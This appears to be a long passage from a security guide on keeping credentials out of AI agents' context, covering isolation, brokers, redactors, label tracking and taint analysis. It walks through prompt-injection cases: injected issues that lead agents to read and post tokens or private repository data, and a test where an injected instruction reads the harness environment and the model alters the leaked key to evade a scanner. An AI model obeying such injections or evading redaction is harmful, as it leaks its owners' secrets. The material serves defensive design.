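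MCP servers have the same problem, but it is harder to see in the code. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the server framework handles an ordinary function that a developer has marked as a tool. The framework runs the function, converts the return value or exception into a response and sends it to the harness, which adds it to the context. The developer's code contains no outgoing request, so a reviewer who searches only for network calls would miss this channel.

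Replacing an error message doesn't always remove the original. If query_orders catches the error and raises a new one that reads "database unavailable", Python normally keeps the first exception attached to the second. If the harness then sends the model the full traceback (the record of calls that led to the error), the model can read both messages. Sending only the new message avoids this.

Error messages can expose secrets that a server prints by mistake. A local MCP server exchanges messages with the harness through standard input and output, and the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), forbids it to write anything else to standard output. But Yan and colleagues found a server function that printed its authentication key there. The Python SDK passes each line it receives to the session as either a message or an exception. The key could therefore reach the model if the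 resulting error quotes the printed line and the harness forwards that error.

### How one tool's log becomes another tool's output

The six-node diagram has an edge from the database tool D to the debug log L but none out of L, although a shell tool can usually read log files. Yan and colleagues describe a real server that put an access token in a web request and then wrote all the request's headers to its debug log. The shop's tool could do the same if it reached the database through a web service.

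A week later, an employee asks why order queries have become slow. The model runs `tail -n 50 debug.log` in the shell, and one of the fifty lines returned contains the header. The two tools never called each other, and the code of each looks reasonable on its own.

This adds an edge from L to the shell, B, in the diagram. With R deleted, the search from E now reaches D, L and B. Property 1 still holds because the shell's output passes through R on its way to the context. Property 2 fails because the shell receives the password without R filtering it first.

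R might not catch the password on the way out either. Many web services use basic authentication, in which the client joins the username and password with a colon and encodes the result. For the shop's original password, "shop:heron-4417" becomes "c2hvcDpoZXJvbi00NDE3". A redactor searching for "heron-4417" would miss the encoded string, and the model could decode it.

MCP servers create more logs of this kind. The July 2026 specification lets a local server write log messages to standard error and lets the harness capture, forward or ignore them. By default, the Python SDK sends them to the harness's own standard error. If anything saves that stream to a file, the file becomes another source that the shell may be able to read.

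The harness's record of past sessions also belongs in the inventory. Claude Code saves transcripts to disk unless the user turns this off. Sarig, whose company sells monitoring for coding agents, says such logs are rarely encrypted and contain every secret that passed through the context. If the agent searched its old transcripts, a password the user pasted in an earlier session could re-enter the context.

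### When the inventory is complete enough to use

The list of channels is ready to use when the reviewer can trace every byte of the model request to a channel on the list. To check this, the reviewer must capture the request after the harness has finished building it. Checking the user's screen is not enough because it may differ from what the model receives. Gemini CLI, for example, keeps separate versions of a tool's result for the model and for display.

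The relevant part of the request is its body. Claude Code sends its ANTHROPIC_API_KEY in a header, where it identifies the customer to Anthropic and does not enter the model context.

As an illustration, one request from the shop's agent might have a body of 9,600 bytes:

| Part of the body | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Tool names, descriptions and schemas | 3,100 |
| System prompt | 2,400 |
| Conversation | 1,250 |
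| Tool results | 2,610 |
| Punctuation and field names that the harness adds | 180 |
| Unexplained | 60 |

The last 60 bytes are `Working directory: /srv/shop/orders Git branch: fix-invoices`. The harness adds this line itself, and no one had listed it. The text is harmless, but it reached the model through a channel that bypasses R, and the reviewer can now find out what else the harness might put there.

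One ordinary request will not include every channel, so the reviewer should also capture sessions in which a tool fails, the harness summarises a long conversation, the user resumes old work, a second agent reports back and a tool takes a screenshot. Material that the model provider adds on its own servers, such as the results of Anthropic's web search, may reach the model without appearing in the captured request. The reviewer has to identify those channels from the provider's documentation.

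No similar count exists for sources, because attributing "412" to a tool result does not establish what the tool read to produce it. The reviewer therefore has to identify what writes to each channel and what that writer can read. The query_orders tool can read one password and one database. The shell can read every variable it inherits, every file its user account can open and every address it can reach, and each of these needs an edge to B.

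## Designing the system so that the path does not exist

A working agent usually has more edges into the shell and the model context than anyone intended. A designer can remove each edge or guard it. The table lists four ways to do this, from strongest to weakest. "The agent's side" means every process that a command written by the model could read or control.

| Design | What happens to the path | What has to work |
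|---|---|---|
| Keep the secret off the agent's side | It has no starting point within the agent's reach | The boundary around the agent |
| Pass only listed environment variables | Unlisted variables stop at the parent process | The list, and a block on other routes to the parent's environment |
| Give the agent a placeholder | The real value goes only from a broker to an outside service | The broker's checks on requests and responses |
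| Redact output | It stays open, with a filter on it | The filter, for every form the secret can take |

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* describes keeping a credential out of the agent's reach as a stronger boundary than narrowing the credential's permissions, which limits the harm it can do. With the credential out of reach, the designer does not have to predict what the model will do or what form a leaked secret will take. An allowlist of variables can withhold settings that a command does not need, and a placeholder can stand in for credentials that it does need.

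### GitHub's separate containers

GitHub runs automated jobs, normally on temporary virtual machines, in response to repository events such as a new bug report. GitHub Agentic Workflows adds a coding agent to these jobs. GitHub's *Under the hood* (March 2026) explains that all parts of an ordinary job trust one another, and that every process can read the credentials in the machine's environment variables and configuration files. An instruction injected into a bug report could therefore make an agent read a token and post it in a public comment.

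GitHub wanted the agent to have no access to secrets, so it divides the machine into containers, which are groups of processes that each have their own view of the files and the network.

| Container | Credentials it holds | What it does for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | No model or tool tokens | Runs the coding agent and its commands |
| API proxy | The token for the model provider | Forwards the agent's model requests with the token |
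| MCP gateway | The credentials for MCP servers | Starts the servers and relays calls to them |
| MCP server | The credential it needs, such as a GitHub access token | Carries out calls and returns results |

A firewall in another container lets the agent reach only approved internet domains. If the shop ran its agent this way, it would set DB_PASSWORD only in the container that runs query_orders, so running printenv in the agent's shell would not print the password.

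The gateway still returns tool results to the agent, so if query_orders put its password in an error message, the agent would receive it. GitHub describes a gateway filter that removes content from untrusted authors but does not check for credentials, so the path from the database tool to the model context still needs its own guard.

The agent also needs compilers, interpreters and scripts, which the host machine already has. Installing them again in the container would duplicate the setup and require GitHub to open the firewall to more download sites. GitHub instead mounts the host's whole file system in the container, read-only, under /host. It lays empty in-memory folders over selected paths, then starts the agent in a chroot jail, which makes /host look like the top of the file system. The agent can run the host's copy of Python but sees an empty folder at each covered path.

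GitHub's *Security Architecture*, in the project's documentation, describes a looser arrangement in which the agent has read-only access to some system folders but can read and write the user's home folder and /tmp. This matters because developers usually keep SSH keys and cloud credentials in the home folder. Under either arrangement, the agent can read a secret in any mounted path that nobody has covered, since a read-only mount still allows reading.

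### What GitHub's design trusts

GitHub assumes that an attacker may fully control the agent's container. It trusts the hardware, the kernel, the software that runs containers, and three privileged containers: the firewall, the API proxy and the MCP gateway. It also trusts the configuration that determines which token goes into which container. A single wrong line in that configuration could give the agent a token even if the isolation worked.

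GitHub's documentation excludes side channels and covert channels from what the system claims to prevent. Containers on one virtual machine share a processor, so code in the agent's container might in principle learn something about the proxy's work from small timing differences. For most users, this is a smaller worry than a credential file that someone forgot to cover.

GitHub advertises that the API proxy holds the tokens, "so the agent never sees them and cannot leak them." This is a fair claim about those tokens, as long as the trusted parts work and no response contains a token, but it doesn't cover other secrets on the machine. The proxy also doesn't stop the agent from using a token it cannot read. GitHub warns against relying on the proxy to authenticate callers inside the agent's container, so an injected command might be able to send model requests at the owner's expense.

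Attackers can also do harm without stealing a credential. SiliconANGLE's *'GitLost' vulnerability let GitHub's AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that researchers at Noma Security obtained private data by posting a single crafted issue in a public repository. GitGuardian explains that the vulnerable workflow could read both public issues and private repositories. The issue manipulated the agent into using its access to the private repositories. Removing that access would have prevented the leak, but hiding the token more thoroughly would not have helped.

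### Covering files one at a time

Covering selected paths protects only the paths that someone listed. GitHub's list grew in stages. In February 2026, the pull request *Implement selective mounting to prevent credential exfiltration* proposed covering five credential files for Docker, GitHub's command-line tool and three package managers. It placed /dev/null over each file, so a program that opened the file would find it empty. A later commit added SSH keys and cloud credentials, and the maintainers merged the change the next day. A month later, the *Daily Security Review* (2026) recommended covering four more SSH files.

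The pull request included twelve tests, some of which checked that listed files appeared empty. Tests like these cannot detect that a file is missing from the list. If a developer at the shop saved the database password in ~/.pgpass, where PostgreSQL's command-line client looks for passwords, neither the original five entries nor the later SSH and cloud entries would cover it.

NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, instead lists the paths the agent may open. According to NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox prevents AI agents from accessing SSH keys* (2026), the Linux kernel blocks any path outside the list. This allowlist is safer because forgetting a path makes a program fail, which someone notices, whereas forgetting a path in GitHub's list leaves the secret readable while everything keeps working. A broad entry, such as the whole home folder, would still expose the SSH keys.

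Isolation can also disrupt daily work. An automated check on GitHub's pull request found Python 3.12.3 and Node.js 20.20.0 in the chroot jail, while the host had Python 3.12.12 and Node.js 24.13.0. A test that passed for the agent might fail on the host. GitHub added an option that restores access to the whole file system for cases where the restrictions cause problems. A user who turns it on to fix a failing build also exposes the credential files.

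### Passing only the variables on a list

For environment variables, an allowlist takes only a few lines. In Codex, the shop could write:

```
[shell_environment_policy]
inherit = "none"
set = { PATH = "/usr/bin" }
```

A shell command then starts without DB_PASSWORD, even though the name contains none of the words that Codex's default filter matches. OpenAI also documents a setting that turns off login shells, which the shop should use if a profile script would set the password again.

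A command can fail when it needs a variable that the list leaves out. Daniel Vaughan notes that the tool then reports only "authentication failed" and doesn't indicate that Codex removed the credential. An engineer might spend an hour checking a correct password. The easy fix is to pass every variable again, but that restores all the edges the list had removed.

Someone also has to keep the list current. Bernstein maintains a separate list for each coding agent it launches. Claude Code, for instance, gets ANTHROPIC_API_KEY, while Gemini gets a Google key and a variable that normally holds the path to a credentials file. Bernstein does not pass database passwords or cloud keys unless the user adds them. But the agent still receives the key for its own model provider, and for Gemini the designer must also consider who can read the credentials file.

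Removing a variable from child processes doesn't remove it from the parent. Microsoft (2026) demonstrated this in the version of Claude Code that runs in GitHub's automated jobs. The shell tool ran in a sandbox, with credentials stripped from its environment by Claude Code, but the file-reading tool ran inside the harness's process. In a lab test, an injected instruction caused this tool to read /proc/self/environ, which holds the environment the harness started with. The file contained ANTHROPIC_API_KEY, and the tool returned the contents to the model.

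Microsoft reported the problem on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5 by blocking the file reader from several files under /proc. The fix closes the route Microsoft found but leaves the key in the harness's environment. If the key had been in a separate proxy, as in GitHub's design, the same file would not have contained it.

### Placeholders and brokers

Some requests cannot work without a credential. A placeholder lets the model write such a request while a broker fills in the real value. In joe-b-security's small coding agent, the model does this with a tool named vault_request. Suppose the shop uses it to track parcels, and the harness stores a courier's access token under the name COURIER_TOKEN with the domain api.courier.example:

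1. The system prompt gives the model the name and the domain, without the token.
2. The model calls vault_request with both and writes the header `Authorization: Bearer {{SECRET}}`.
3. The harness checks that the domain matches the name, then sends the request to a broker on the same machine.
4. The broker repeats the check, replaces {{SECRET}} with the token and sends the request to the stored domain.
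5. The response passes through a redactor and enters the model context.

The broker takes the destination from its own records, so an injected instruction cannot send the token to another domain. A sandbox also stops shell commands from contacting outside addresses directly. The harness will not start with a secrets file unless this restriction is on.

The broker replaces {{SECRET}} wherever it appears, so it works with any service, whether the credential belongs in a header, the address or the body. But if the courier lets customers attach a public note to a parcel, an injected instruction could get the model to put {{SECRET}} in the note, and the broker would publish the token on the approved domain. Replacing the placeholder only in the field where the service expects a credential would prevent this.

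Tighter limits on where each secret can be sent also help. joe-b-security recommends that a production version restrict each secret to particular paths and request methods. Strands Agents' *Strands Shell Security Model* describes a sandboxed shell that ties each credential to a URL prefix, so a token for one part of a service need not work elsewhere on the same domain. The shell also removes the credential if the service redirects the request.

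A broker is of little use if the agent can read the secret elsewhere. In joe-b-security's trial, the shell could open the broker's secrets file, which left the exact-text redactor as the only protection. joe-b-security describes the plain file as a stand-in for a proper secrets manager.

### Harness's broker

The software company Harness (2026) uses operating-system permissions to close this gap. The details come from the company's own account, which also reports release tests and a replay of a real breach.

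The agent, the broker and a network proxy run in one container, each as a different operating-system user. The container starts with full privileges, sets file permissions and network rules, and then runs each process as its restricted user. Before the agent starts, a program checks the name of every environment variable. If a name looks like that of a secret, the program moves the value to a store that only the broker's user can read and leaves a unique placeholder in the agent's environment.

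The agent's model key might then be a placeholder made of "hbroker-" followed by random characters. A second variable directs model requests to the broker, which inserts the real key before forwarding them. Each placeholder works for only one host, so an attacker who copied it could not make the broker send the real key to another host. This is easier to adopt than a special tool such as vault_request because developers pass secrets under their usual names and don't have to write code for each service.

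The convenience depends on each secret's name fitting the convention. DB_PASSWORD probably would, but suppose the shop passes the whole connection address as ORDERS_DSN (DSN is a common abbreviation for such an address). Harness does not say what happens to a secret whose name does not fit, but the program would likely treat it as an ordinary setting and leave it in the agent's environment. The broker would not recognise it in a response either, because it never received the value, so one badly chosen name would disable both protections. A safer rule would replace every variable with a placeholder except those on a short list of harmless ones, though this would break some programs.

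Replacing text also works only for services that receive the credential as text. In PostgreSQL's usual login method, the client computes a proof from the password, so a broker has nothing to replace and would have to handle the login itself.

Harness handles cloud credentials separately because programs use them to sign requests. Its broker acts as a metadata server and issues short-lived credentials on demand. Metadata servers normally give credentials to any program that requests them. To check Harness's claim that its agents never hold a real key, a reviewer should test whether a shell command can get one of these credentials from the broker and print it.

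The network restrictions also depend on where the container runs. A kernel rule prevents the agent from bypassing the proxy, but Harness turns it on only where the machine running the job can grant the privilege it requires. Elsewhere, the design relies on settings and a program that inspects commands for attempts to bypass the proxy.

### When a service sends the credential back

A broker creates a new path that an architecture diagram can easily omit. The credential leaves with the request, but the service also sends a response. Suppose the courier rejects the shop's token and returns an error with status 401:

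```
{"error": "token courier-58201937 has expired"}
```

The agent sent only a placeholder. The broker replaced it with the real token, courier-58201937, and the courier copied that token into its error response. If the broker relays the response unchanged, the token has a path from the broker to the courier, then to the agent and into the model context. Binding the placeholder to one host does not prevent this, because the request went to the correct host.

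Harness found that real services occasionally return credentials in their responses, so its broker removes them before passing the responses on. A broker is well placed to do this because it inserted the secret and has the exact value to search for. It still has to handle every form in which the service might return that value. For instance, if the service compresses its response, the broker must decompress it before searching.

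Other services might return the credential in a header, in a redirect address or in a later reply to a different request. The broker therefore has to check whole responses, including successful ones. It can also drop response headers that the agent doesn't need and replace detailed login errors with a fixed message. The model would then see "courier login failed", which is less helpful for debugging but cannot contain the token.

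### How redactors work and fail

A redactor recognises a secret only by its text, whereas a system that tracks labels follows data from its source. Some redactors search for encoded copies of a secret as well as its exact value. The next table compares a redactor that searches only for the exact password, heron-4417, with one that also searches for the base64 and URL-encoded forms of the whole password. Base64 is a common way of writing data using only letters, digits and a few symbols.

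| Form in the output | Example | Exact match | With encoded forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | heron-4417 | Removed | Removed |
| Base64 of the password | aGVyb24tNDQxNw== | Missed | Removed |
| Base64 of the username and password | c2hvcDpoZXJvbi00NDE3 | Missed | Missed |
| Hexadecimal | 6865726f6e2d34343137 | Missed | Missed |
| A fragment | heron-44 | Missed | Missed |
| A password not on the list | plover-9032 | Missed | Missed |

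The base64 of "shop:heron-4417" gets through because base64 encodes three characters at a time, and the five characters of "shop:" change how the password is split into groups, and so how it is encoded. A redactor can allow for this by searching for three strings, one for each possible alignment, that stay the same whatever text surrounds the password: aGVyb24tNDQx, cm9uLTQ0 and ZXJvbi00NDE3. The last of these appears in the table's longer base64 string.

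If output arrives in parts, the redactor also has to detect secrets that are split between them. If the longest secret has n characters, the redactor can hold back the last n − 1 characters of each part until the next one arrives, which delays the output slightly. Encoded forms are often longer than the secret itself, so n has to cover those too.

No list of encodings covers everything a program could do to a value. A command could reverse a password, put spaces between its letters or encrypt it. *The model is trusted-but-verified, not adversarial*, a design note for a coding-agent extension, therefore calls redaction a backstop against accidents and accepts that it will miss some encodings and fragments. This is sensible because accidental leaks often contain the exact value, as when a program prints its settings, while an attacker who controls the shell can choose a form the redactor will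 miss.

The redactor also needs a list of the secrets to remove. GitHub's system collects the secrets that a workflow refers to by name and removes exact matches from saved files before uploading them. A login token that a server issued during the job would not be on that list. GitHub leaves the first three characters of each secret visible to help with debugging, so the "her" in heron-4417 would remain in the saved file. The filter runs after the agent has finished, so it hides secrets from people who download the files but cannot keep the secrets out of the model context.

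Scanners that look for known credential formats can find secrets that nobody listed, but the shop's password has no recognisable format. Scanners can also miss a key in a known format if it is changed slightly. In Microsoft's test, the model altered the Anthropic key before printing it, and GitHub's scanner did not detect it.

Redaction can also interfere with legitimate work. If the database password were "orders", an exact-match redactor would remove that word from ordinary text, which is one reason to leave short values unredacted. When the agent edits a configuration file, the model reads a marker where the password should be and may write the marker back, overwriting the real password. A harness can prevent this by making the agent change individual lines instead of rewriting the whole file.

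### Costs, and a choice for the shop

A separate process or container takes the most work to set up, since someone has to deploy it, monitor it and restart it after failures. After that, it needs attention mainly when the tools change. An allowlist is quick to write but needs updating whenever a command requires another variable. A broker needs an entry for each service and new code for each unfamiliar login method. A redactor is easy to add, but when the shop changes its password, the redactor must receive the new value before any tool can print it.

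The shop's database password justifies running query_orders in a separate process. The administrator can give DB_PASSWORD only to that tool and run it under its own operating-system user, so that shell commands cannot read its environment through /proc. The tool should write its debug log to a folder that the agent's shell cannot open.

P is the new store for the password, and the other nodes have the same letters as before. If we delete the redactor R, a search from P reaches only the database tool D and its log L. The shell B cannot read the log or the tool's environment, so both of the designer's properties hold for this password on the new diagram. The return path from D to the model still needs a guard. The tool can return the fixed text "database unavailable" and keep the details in its log, with R as a second check.

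A broker can hold the courier's token because the service accepts it in a header, and an API proxy can hold the model key. The shell needs only PATH, HOME and a few other harmless variables.

The shop's developers will also want the agent to run tests that need a database. They can give the shell a password for a test database that contains only invented orders. The model could then read this password, but it would not give access to anything the shop needs to protect, provided it does not also work on the real database.

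## Tracking labels while the agent runs

A separate process or a broker suits a credential that the designer can locate in advance, but some secrets are harder to locate. Suppose the shop keeps its website's code in a public GitHub repository and its deployment settings, including the courier's token, in a private one. The agent reads files from both with the same tool.

### When one tool returns both public and secret data

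An information-flow graph represents this file-reading tool as a single node with a single edge to the model context. The graph can't allow the agent to read the public code without also allowing it to read the token, because whether a result is secret depends on which file the model asked for.

GitHub's MCP server has such a tool, named get_file_contents. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) proposes two remedies. A developer can split the tool into get_public_file and get_private_file, which gives the graph two nodes. Alternatively, the tool can return a label with each result, so the harness can treat private and public files differently.

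GitHub's server now has an option to return labels. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, the server marks files and issues from public repositories as "public" and "untrusted", and those from private repositories as "private" and "trusted". "Trusted" and "untrusted" are integrity labels, which record whether an attacker could have written the data. Public issues are untrusted because anyone can post one.

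The harness also keeps a label for the model context. When a tool result enters the context, the harness joins the result's label with the context's, keeping the more restrictive value for each part of the label. When the model requests a tool call, the call and its arguments take the context's label. A policy engine, an ordinary program, then checks whether data with that label may go where the tool would send it. In FIDES, Costa and colleagues attach the labels with wrapper functions around the tools. A label can cover a whole result or a single field.

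### A three-step trace

An employee asks the agent to answer issue 88 in the shop's public repository. The issue contains an injected instruction to read deploy.yaml, the private file that holds the courier's token, and post its contents. The context starts with the labels "public" and "trusted".

| Step | Tool call | Label of the result | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read issue 88 | Public, untrusted | Public, untrusted |
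| 2 | Read deploy.yaml | Private, trusted | Private, untrusted |
| 3 | Post a comment on issue 88 | None, because the policy engine blocks the call | Private, untrusted |

In step 3, the comment takes the context's private label, but its destination is public. If the model had used the same tool in step 2 to read a file from the public repository, the context would have stayed public and the policy engine would have allowed the comment.

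The check kept the token out of the comment, but the model had already read the token in step 2. This kind of tracking controls only what leaves the context. To keep the token from the model, the harness has to run a check before sending each model request and treat the context as a public destination. Costa and colleagues normally check only tool calls because they regard requests to the model as harmless, but they say their design can also check those requests where that assumption is wrong.

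### Why labels spread

The policy engine would have blocked the comment in step 3 even if the comment had been only "Thanks, we are looking into it", because the engine compares labels and does not examine the text. It is this strict because text that looks harmless can still reveal something about the token. For example, an injected instruction could make the model begin with "Thanks" if the token starts with a letter and with "Thank you" if it starts with a digit. Since nobody can reliably work out which parts of the context influenced a reply, the safe rule is to give the reply the combined label of everything in the context.

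The result is over-labelling, in which data carries a more restrictive label than its content requires. It grows during a session because each request repeats the conversation so far. In Microsoft's example, Alex's agent reads an email from Priya with sales figures and another from Marco, who may not see the figures. Only Alex may read anything derived from both emails, so the agent needs Alex's approval to reply to Marco, even if the reply only agrees to a lunch date.

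Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. They gave a simple agent one label for its whole context and ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Adding policy checks cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 93.3 to 20 per cent in Slack and from 98.8 to 37.5 per cent in banking. These runs contained no attacks, so the checks were blocking legitimate work. The share hardly fell in travel, because most of the travel tools may run after the agent has read untrusted data.

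Some researchers try to narrow the label. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others, which finds the messages that influenced a reply and generates the reply again from those messages alone. The new reply needs only the labels of those messages. A poor choice of messages mostly harms the quality of the answer, since the model writes it without seeing the rest. RTBAS, a 2025 system by Zhong and others, builds on this idea and estimates influence either from the model's attention (the weights it gives to parts of its input) or by asking another language model.

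### FIDES and hidden variables

FIDES keeps the context's label low by leaving out tool results whose labels are more restrictive than the context's. The harness stores each of these results in its own memory and gives the model only a variable name, such as #get_file_contents_0. The model can use that name as an argument in a later tool call, and the harness substitutes the real value, with its label, just before the policy check.

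Suppose the shop's agent has opened issue 88 and then requests deploy.yaml. The model receives only the variable name and never reads the token in the file, so the context stays public and the agent can still post a reply. If the injected instruction makes the model post the variable, the harness substitutes the file's contents, and the policy engine finds the private label and blocks the call.

Many tasks require reading the hidden data. FIDES gives the model a tool, inspect, which puts a variable's value into the context and raises the context's label. Another tool, query_llm, sends the value to a separate "quarantined" model that has no tools, and stores the answer in a new variable. The main model can restrict the answer to a fixed form. For example, it can require a yes or no on whether any email requests a meeting, and inspect only that answer. A policy can then permit further tool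 calls, because a single yes or no is too short to carry an injected instruction.

Credentials need stricter settings. A policy should keep them from the quarantined model too, because it is also a model and often runs on another company's servers. The hiding rule also depends on the context's current label. Once the model has inspected one private value, the context becomes private, and the harness puts later private results straight into it. To keep credentials out, a designer can give them their own label above "private" and forbid inspect from opening anything that carries it.

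FIDES guarantees that a tool call runs only if its labels satisfy the policy. For confidentiality, this amounts to explicit secrecy, so an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. In their tests, Costa and colleagues hid results only when they were untrusted. Trusted private data still went into the context, and policies controlled where it could go next. The experiments therefore provide evidence about stopping injected instructions, but little evidence about how well an agent works when it cannot read its secrets.

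### The dispute over who enforces the policy

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026), Shim, Karim and colleagues criticised FIDES for leaving all its policy enforcement to the language model. They argued that this makes FIDES vulnerable to attacks that disguise a disclosure as routine work. In one of their attacks, Emily wants to learn about Mark's health. She fills a shared page with true and invented records about him and asks an agent that holds his real records to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing sensitive, but the remaining entries show Emily which records are true.

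The criticism does not match FIDES's published algorithm. After the model proposes a tool call, the planning loop checks the call against the policy. It stops if the call breaks the policy and runs the tool otherwise. The loop is ordinary code, and the model neither assigns the labels nor decides whether the call passes. A Microsoft account by members of the FIDES team, which predates the criticism, also describes the policy engine as independent of the model's judgement.

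Some policies depend on the model's judgement. Microsoft's example policy for chat messages approves any message that the model wrote in a trusted context, even if some members of the channel aren't allowed to read the content. The reasoning is that no attacker could have prompted the message, so the user must have wanted it. But if the model misunderstands the user, the policy lets it send private data to those members. Checking the list of readers every time would prevent this, but it would interrupt the user more often.

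Nobody has shown that Emily's trick works on FIDES. Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES because, they explain, it serves a different purpose and does not plug into their benchmark. Under FIDES's rules, a model that has read Mark's records has a confidential context, so each deletion it requests is confidential too. The policy engine should block deletions on a page that Emily can read if the designer's policy treats deleting as a way of sending information, but a designer could easily overlook the need for that rule.

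Their own defence, FlowSeal, also relies on a model. Its code intercepts every outgoing tool call, but when protected data may be going to an unknown recipient, a separate language model decides whether the output is safe. This model does not see the attacker's conversation, which makes it harder to mislead. In tests of an attack that presents disclosure as collaborative work, FlowSeal cut the share of sensitive items leaked from 52.2 to 0.5 per cent. However, its formal guarantee does not cover the checking model's mistakes.

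### GAAP and the untrusted model

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, April 2026) presents GAAP, which is designed on the assumption that an attacker can read everything in the model context and control everything the model writes. The company that runs the model counts as an outside party, so the model may read a private value only if the user has agreed to share it with that company.

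The user's private values are in a store that shows the model only their names. If the shop used GAAP to track a parcel, a request would go as follows:

1. The model learns that the store has an item named courier_token, and writes a short plan: look up the item, call the courier's tracking tool with it, and print the result.
2. GAAP's interpreter runs the plan. It fetches the token and labels it with its name.
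3. Before the tracking call, the interpreter checks whether the user has allowed courier_token to go to the courier. If there is no earlier answer, it asks the user and stores the reply.
4. The interpreter makes the call, labels the response and prints it for the user. The model does not see the response unless the plan asks for that and the user has allowed it.

GAAP's plan is written in a small language designed for this kind of analysis. If the plan branches on a private value, the interpreter labels every instruction that depends on the branch. A blocked call returns an error with the same label, so a later step cannot reveal the block undetected. GAAP therefore covers leaks through the plan's branches, which explicit secrecy does not cover.

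GAAP also logs what each outside party has received. Once the courier has the token, GAAP labels all the courier's later responses courier_token, since any of them might contain it. Every parcel status would then be as sensitive as the token, unless someone annotates the tracking tool to state that its responses never include the token. But the courier in the earlier example copied an expired token into its error message. With the annotation in place, GAAP could make that error available to the model labeled only as a parcel status. An annotation therefore works like a redactor on the graph, and a reviewer has to check it just as carefully.

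GAAP builds on CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and others, in which a model writes a program from the user's request before it has seen any tool results. CaMeL treats the request as trusted and plans only once. GAAP lets the model see selected results and write a further plan, and every call in the new plan inherits the labels of those results. Stanley and colleagues designed GAAP for personal assistants with well-defined tools. They exclude coding agents because the shell scripts these agents write are hard to analyse, so GAAP would not cover the shop's shell tool. GAAP also does not protect secrets that users type into their requests, or stop injected instructions that cause harm without disclosing anything.

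### Labels at a gateway and across requests

SAMOS, the system that Ntousakis built, tracks labels in a gateway between the harness and its MCP servers. A developer or administrator labels the data each tool reads and writes as high or low confidentiality, and the gateway keeps one label for the session. In the case study, an issue in a public repository contains an injected instruction to read a private repository. The session already has a low label, so the gateway blocks the read. This keeps the private file out of the context, but it would also block an employee who needed that file to fix the issue. In a session that starts with a high label, private data enters the context as usual.

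Labels must also persist between requests. An agent might fetch deploy.yaml on Monday, save it, and use it again on Tuesday in a context that starts as public. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) stores each result with its label and shows later planning steps only a description. The model writes this description before the tool runs, so the description cannot contain the result.

SPA generates one complete plan for each request and checks all its labels before running any tool, so an unsafe plan never starts. Because the check comes first, the labels can't depend on what a call actually returns. SPA instead gives each tool a fixed minimum label for its results, so get_file_contents would again need the same label for public and private files.

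### Measured costs

The published results for the four systems are hard to compare because they use different models and baselines. The FIDES figures are averages that give AgentDojo's four settings equal weight.

| System | What it trusts | Tests | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | The user's messages, the models, tool descriptions, labels and policies | AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | 84% for an unprotected agent, 50% with FIDES |
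| GAAP | Its own software, tool annotations and the user's decisions | AgentDojo, AgentDyn (60 tasks) and 20 tasks of its own, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Similar to an unprotected agent on AgentDojo, 10% worse on AgentDyn, two fewer of its own 20 |
| SPA | The user's request, labels and tool policies | AgentDojo, with GPT-5.4 nano | 53% without label checks, 29% with them |
| SAMOS | The tools and their annotations | One case study | Not measured |

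With its policy checks on, FIDES stopped every attack that would have broken a policy, while 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent. Twenty-one attacks succeeded when the checks were off, because the model could inspect a hidden variable and then follow the instructions in it. How much FIDES reduces task completion depends heavily on the model. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES without checks came within 6.3 percentage points of the unprotected agent's completion rate.

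GAAP blocked all seven kinds of attack in its tests. Its AgentDojo and AgentDyn results assume the user approves every disclosure, so they include the effect of working through plans but not the effect of refusals. GAAP took an average of 188 seconds per task, compared with 28 for the unprotected agent, and cost nearly three times as much to run. When it could reuse earlier answers, it asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task. Some failures came from planning too early. In one task, the plan barred the model from repeating a checkout, but the website then required a one-time code and a second attempt.

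SPA's label checks added little measurable security on AgentDojo. With planning done before reading any results, attacks succeeded in only four of 949 runs even without the checks, which then stopped those four. But the checks also rejected about 53 per cent of all runs, mostly because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark hardly tests attacks planted in stored data and triggered by a later request, where the checks might matter more.

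### Flows the tracker does not see

All these systems label data at particular points, usually where a tool returns a result. Data that enters any other way has no label, or the wrong one. Microsoft has added experimental label tracking to GitHub's command-line coding agent, but it enforces policies only for selected tools on GitHub's MCP server. If the shop's developer has a local copy of the private repository, a shell command could read deploy.yaml from that copy without the "private" label the server would have attached.

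FIDES's rule for tool results depends on a list of what each tool reads and writes. If the list omits the debug log that query_orders writes to, the password loses its label in the log, and the shell can read it back as public text. An exception can also bypass a wrapper that labels returned values, just as it bypassed the redactor in the simple harness.

Treating unlabelled data as private turns some of these gaps into blocked calls, which developers notice. It does not help with data the designer has wrongly declared public. For example, FIDES treats tool descriptions as public, so it would not catch a password in the database server's description.

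## Searching the code for leaking paths

A run-time tracker can detect a flow only when the agent runs the code that causes it. If query_orders returns its password only when the database is down, the tracker can't detect the leak until the database fails. Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can check the error branch in advance. Static taint analysis marks data from a source and determines from the code whether marked data can reach a sink.

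### Following a password through ten lines

Suppose the shop's database tool is an MCP server. Its handler, the function that runs when the model calls the tool, has ten lines:

```
 1  @server.tool()
 2  def query_orders(sql):
 3      password = os.environ["DB_PASSWORD"]
 4      address = make_address("shop", password)
 5      try:
 6          rows = run_query(address, sql)
 7      except DatabaseError:
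 8          details = {"error": "query failed", "address": address}
 9          return details
10      return rows
```

The function make_address, in another file, joins the username, password and host name into one connection address.

Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, list the rules by which MCP-BiFlow, their taint analyser for MCP servers, passes marks from one value to the next. With DB_PASSWORD as the source and the handler's return value as the sink, the rules apply to this code as follows:

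| Line | Rule | What the analyser marks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Assigning a marked value marks the variable | `password` |
| 4 | Passing a marked argument marks the function's parameter | The password parameter inside make_address |
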